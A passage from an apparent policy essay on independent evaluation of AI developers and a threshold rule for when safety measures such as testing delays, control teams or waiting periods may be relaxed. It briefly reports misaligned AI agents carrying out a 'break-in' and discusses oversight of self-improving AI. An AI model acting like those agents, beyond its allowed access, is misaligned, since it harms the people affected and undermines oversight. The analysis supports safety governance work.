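Payment is the easiest problem to fix. Developers could pay a compulsory levy into a common fund, which would pay evaluators at a fixed rate. METR's November assessment took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Assessing six companies twice a year would take a little over six person-years. Even at a generous $1 million per person-year, this would cost about 0.001% of what the four largest data centre operators were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. The companies shouldn't control the fund, though, because they may all prefer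 lenient evaluators.

A public body could also assign the evaluators, so that no company could shop around for a lenient one or dismiss one whose findings it disliked. Officials might still favour an evaluator who makes the country's companies look safe or ahead of foreign rivals, but a lottery among qualified organisations would make this harder. Amodei's November plan for legislation includes both audits and embedded evaluators. The evaluators would be more independent if the law also took the choice of evaluator away from companies like his.

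Where secrecy is justified, a few cleared readers could see the whole report and say publicly whether the redacted version is fair. METR did something like this for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report. But METR wrote the November 2026 assessment itself, so someone else would have to read that one, ideally someone who doubts its conclusions. That reader could say whether the hidden evidence favours METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. The readers would have to keep secrets, as outsiders already do. METR, for example, sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, as it explains in *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

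None of this helps if a company refuses to cooperate. A regulator or court with the power to demand documents could still get the evidence, as lawsuits eventually did with the tobacco companies. It would need to make specific requests, since a company can answer a vague one with large numbers of irrelevant documents. METR's list of the evidence it could not discuss would be a good place to start.

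Employees may know about problems that no evaluator has thought to look for, but they can lose a great deal by speaking out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose his shares. OpenAI dropped the threat to former employees' shares after it became public. Legal protection should cover people who report concerns about speed as well as those who report accidents, and it should let them disclose commercial secrets to a regulator. An employee can be mistaken or have a grudge, so the regulator should treat a report as a reason to ask for the records, not as proof.

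## Deciding whether safety effort may be relaxed

A good independent check gives an estimate of how likely AI progress is to be gradual and correctable. A company or government still has to decide how high that probability must be before it shortens its tests or drops a rule. That threshold depends on how much relaxing safety effort would save and how much harm it could do if the forecast is wrong.

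### The threshold

Let p be the probability that progress is gradual and correctable. Let S be what society saves by relaxing some piece of safety effort, and D the extra loss it should expect from relaxing if progress is not gradual and correctable. (Assume for simplicity that the saving disappears in that case, because someone has to rebuild what the company cut.) Relaxing gains S with probability p and loses D with probability 1 − p, so it pays only if

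p > D ÷ (S + D)

| Size of D | p must exceed | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to S | 50% | None |
| 2 times S | 67% | 1.3 |
| 20 times S | 95% | 13 |
| 100 times S | 99% | 67 |

D is the size of the harm multiplied by how much relaxing raises its probability. Amodei wrote in September that agents as misaligned as those in OpenAI's July break-in, but more capable, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the damage would be $400 billion, and that skipping a test saves $1 billion but makes the damage 5 percentage points more likely if progress isn't correctable. D is then $20 billion, and p must exceed 95 percent to justify skipping the test. If the test would rarely catch such agents, so that skipping it raises the probability of damage by only half a percentage point, D is $2 billion and a p of 67 percent is enough. The same forecast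 can therefore justify dropping one test and keeping another.

### How much evidence it takes

Suppose a listener starts with p at 60 percent, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and D is 20 times S. The odds have to reach 20 to 1, which takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 13. A developer's assurance, with the likelihood ratio of 1.29 used to calculate the discount, raises p only to 66 percent. From the same start, two independent checks with likelihood ratios of 4 each raise the odds to 24 to 1, or 96 percent, which is just enough.

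The two checks might be an audit of how fast the company repairs faults and an outside team's own search for faults. If the outside team instead works from the company's incident log, as the audit did, both checks will miss any fault the log omits. After a good result on the first check, the second might then come out well 90 percent of the time if progress is correctable and 60 percent of the time if it isn't, a ratio of only 1.5. The odds that progress is correctable then reach 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent, and the company should maintain its safety effort.

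When D is 100 times S, even three independent checks worth 4 each fall slightly short, at 96 to 1.

The starting figure also has to cover the whole claim, which is that progress will be both gradual and correctable. A listener who thinks progress has a 60 percent chance of being gradual, and a 75 percent chance of being correctable if it is gradual, should start at 45 percent. Two independent checks would then bring p to 93 percent, which is below the bar.

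### Whether the effort can come back in time

Relaxing safety effort is less dangerous if the company can reverse it before anything irreversible happens. That requires enough time between the first warning and the arrival of the danger for people to confirm the warning, agree to act, and get the old protection working again.

In his September essay, Amodei treated the July break-in as a warning and worried that agents could do far greater damage within 6 to 12 months. A cautious planner would use the lower figure, about 26 weeks, as a rough warning time.

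Suppose a company has cut its testing before each release from eight weeks to two. After a warning, it needs three weeks to confirm the problem and decide how to respond, then eight weeks to fully test its next model. The total is 11 weeks, which is less than the warning time of 26 weeks, so this case passes. It would still pass if progress doubled in speed, which would cut the warning time to 13 weeks, but not if progress tripled in speed, which would cut it to about nine.

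Suppose the company has disbanded a team that studied how to control its models. It would need the same three weeks to decide to rebuild the team, six months to hire replacements, and perhaps another six months before they knew the systems well enough to be useful. That is more than a year, which is too long even on the longer estimate of the warning time.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment safety team in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites reporting that the company never gave the team the 20 percent of its computing power it had promised. This is a reason to doubt a developer's promise to rebuild a safety team after a warning.

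| Measure | How quickly it can return | What may not return |
|---|---|---|
| Testing delay | With the next model | Copies of an untested model that people have already downloaded |
| Wait before staff use a new model | With the next model | The research that the last model has already sped up |
| Chips for safety research | Days or weeks | The months of research that nobody did |
| Outside evaluators' access | Weeks, if the same people are available | Their familiarity with the company's systems |
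| Safety team | A year or more | Experienced staff who have gone elsewhere |
| Security | Weeks to months | Models and methods that someone has stolen |

These times are rough judgements, and a company could measure its own by holding a drill. A company that has never held back a model on short notice doesn't know that it can. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists the ability to hold back AI development as one of three things that make it safer, alongside safety research and the ability to judge risk. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

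The threshold for p depends on how likely the company is to restore its tests in time. If that chance is 90 percent, D falls from 20 times S to 2 times S, and p has to exceed only 67 percent. A single independent check with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises p from 60 to 86 percent, so the company may shorten the tests. If the company has only a 10 percent chance of rebuilding the team in time, D is still 18 times S, and p has to exceed about 95 percent.

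All this assumes that a warning comes and that people recognise it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for danger signs to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A planner should therefore leave a wide margin, for example by requiring that safety effort can be restored within half the shortest credible warning time.

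### Who has to prove it

A developer that wants to relax a safety measure should have to show that relaxing it is safe, because the developer holds most of the evidence and gains most of the saving, while other people bear much of the harm. In the example with a $20 billion expected loss, a company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage would count D as $2 billion. It would sincerely think 67 percent confidence was enough, when counting everyone's losses would require 95 percent.

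In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expect companies to underinvest in preventing harm to people other than their customers, such as pedestrians hit by a car with faulty brakes. Buyers also can't easily judge the safety of a complex AI model. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote this. They concluded that the risk of irreversible catastrophic harm must be very low and that the evidence for that estimate must be acceptable. By contrast, OpenAI's later remark that its caution over GPT-2 had been outsized suggests that people who want a delay should have to justify it.

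*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could meet the burden of proof. The developer would write a structured argument, called a safety case, that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe over a set period. Regulators would set a maximum probability of catastrophe, such as 0.1 percent, and a lower one for worse outcomes. Other people would write an opposing "risk case". Approval would last only for the set period, and auditors could revoke it sooner if new evidence undermined the argument.

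A limit of 0.1 percentage points on added risk can be stricter than the threshold rule. Suppose p is 95 percent, and relaxing a measure makes catastrophe 5 percentage points more likely if the forecast is wrong. Relaxing it then adds 0.25 points to the overall risk, which is 2.5 times the limit. To stay within the limit, p would have to be at least 98 percent. A regulator can require a measure to stay in place unless relaxing it passes both tests.

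Westover doubts that safety cases can work yet, because he thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve, so dangerous models would go ahead with official approval. This is a good reason to distrust a safety case that an auditor has accepted, but the burden of proof still falls on whoever wants to relax a safety measure. If nobody can make a convincing case for relaxing it, the measure should stay.

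### The case for lighter precaution

Safety effort can lead to deaths, as well as cost money, if it delays medical cures. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a disease kills a million people a year, delaying its cure by two months leads to about 167,000 more deaths, which S should include. But many safety measures, such as keeping an incident log, don't delay cures. Neither does a rule against using a new model to build its successor, since medical researchers can still use that model.

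Rivals who don't wait also weaken the case for waiting. If a careless competitor would cause half of the harm anyway, a company's own effort can prevent only the other half. D then falls from 20 times S to 10 times S, and the required confidence drops from 95 to 91 percent. Competition therefore weakens the case much less than companies often imply, unless rivals would cause nearly all of the harm anyway.

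Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race, while one that offers to cooperate may slow them down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That helps only while the Chinese companies are behind. Westover estimates the American lead at several months, so the United States could delay briefly on its own without losing its lead, but not for several years.

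In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest argument for light precaution. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, with people staying in control. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, so a system that badly misreads its instructions should fail early, while the damage is small. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, and later measurements settled the question.

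Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the threshold rule. Estimating p properly requires a record of similar past events or a precise model, and neither exists for AI. Forecasters' estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

Nobody can measure the probability that AI progress will be gradual, but this is not a reason to relax safety effort. A person who can't tell whether the probability is 50 or 90 percent has no grounds for saying that it exceeds 95 percent. Astronomers faced similar uncertainty about an asteroid that might have hit Earth, and they kept tracking it until they knew it would miss.

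The argument is stronger against burdensome new restrictions, and Kapoor and Narayanan mostly use it that way in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They want stronger justification for a restriction if it targets harms that have not yet happened, burdens toolmakers instead of people who misuse the tools, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer building resilience through measures such as better defences for hospitals and power grids, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. These measures also make it safer to relax others, because they limit damage and give people more time to respond.

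In September 2026, Narayanan still doubted that automating individual tasks would cause any sudden jump. But he wrote in a note that month that human control could break down once AI runs the whole process of building its successor. He thought regulators would do better to target this than to limit computing power. So even a leading advocate of light precaution would consider restricting full recursive self-improvement.

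### Waiting or pausing

Amodei's November plan includes a restriction of this kind. A company that trains a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January, and says it used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

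These waits would probably delay more powerful AI by weeks or months, not years. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has modelled them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports these median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
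| 14 days' wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates that postponing the training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the estimate is slightly too low.

Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation. The delays aren't longer because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly weaker.

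Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If each day of waiting delayed superintelligence by 2.1 days, as in the 60-day case, a one-year delay would require waiting about 174 days, close to the six months Westover suggests as a stopgap. The wait needed is probably longer, because each additional day gains less. Anthropic's 14 days are useful mainly as practice, a benefit Lifland also recognises.

Lifland and his colleagues want to go much further. They call for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. Development of the most dangerous systems would resume once people were highly confident that they knew how to build them safely. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

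In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei's offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

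Critics and supporters of a pause also disagree about whether AI development would restart afterward. The pseudonymous blogger wolajacy argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) that investment drives progress and would be hard to revive once it stopped. On that view, S includes a real chance of permanently losing the benefits of superintelligence. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people won't forget about a technology they want. She considers the stakes of regulating too much tiny compared with those of regulating too little. Investment in AI has collapsed and recovered before, which supports Grace's view, but a recovery could take years. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that a country might resume in a worse position than when it stopped. He prefers adjusting the speed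 of development to how secure and resilient society is.

A pause also has to produce useful research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that goes on running its existing systems during a pause. If researchers learn nothing, the pause only prolongs the public's exposure to those systems. If they do learn, a pause of δ months is worth

(1 − e^(−mδ)) ÷ m

effective months, where m is the monthly rate at which research reduces the risk. With m at 0.086, as in one of the paper's examples, a 12-month pause is worth about 7.5 effective months and a 24-month pause about 10. The second year therefore adds about a third as much as the first. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and that today's models teach them a great deal.

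We can use the threshold rule to show that a company hasn't justified cutting its present safety effort, but not to choose between waiting and pausing. A pause would add to that effort, so its supporters have to show that the extra protection outweighs the drawbacks.

### When the rule permits relaxing

Someone could object that if D is large enough, developers could never relax their safety effort. If D is a million times S, p must exceed 99.9999 percent, and no evidence about a technology this complicated could justify such confidence. If D is infinite, as some people think it is for human extinction, p would have to be 100 percent.

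Keeping a safety measure can increase the risk of catastrophe if it occupies people who could reduce that risk more by doing other work. Suppose 20 engineers run a test that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but could lower it by 0.3 points by working on security instead. They should move to security, however bad the catastrophe would be. When every option carries some chance of an extreme loss, people should compare those chances directly.

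D also belongs to a particular measure, so it can be small even when the worst outcome is terrible. The rule permits relaxing a measure in any of these conditions:

- Another measure that is staying in place catches the same faults, so D is small.
- The company has shown in a drill that it can restore the measure well within the warning time, and p exceeds the lower bar that results.
- The staff or money it frees will prevent more harm elsewhere, and the company has committed them to that work.
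- Independent checks with separate data have raised p above the full bar.

Permission should cover one safety measure and one generation of models, because a new model can change both D and the warning time. It should lapse unless the company renews it with new evidence. A company that keeps meeting the conditions can go on relaxing indefinitely.

### A test for the next assurance

A reader can apply the rule to a developer's next assurance on a single sheet of paper:

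1. Write down what the developer claims and which safety measure the claim is supposed to make unnecessary. If it claims only that progress will have no jumps, the measure stays.
2. Estimate how long the measure would take to restore and the shortest credible warning time. If restoring it would take more than half the warning time, assume that it can't come back in time.
3. Estimate S and D for everyone affected, not just the company, and work out D ÷ (S + D).
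4. Write down p before counting the assurance. Update it with the assurance and any outside checks, and give little extra weight to checks that share data.
5. Read the best argument that relaxing would be dangerous, preferably by someone who has seen the developer's evidence, and revise p and D if it is convincing.
6. Write down the date on which permission would end and the observations that would end it sooner.
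7. Relax the measure only if p is still above the bar with the highest value of D that seems credible.
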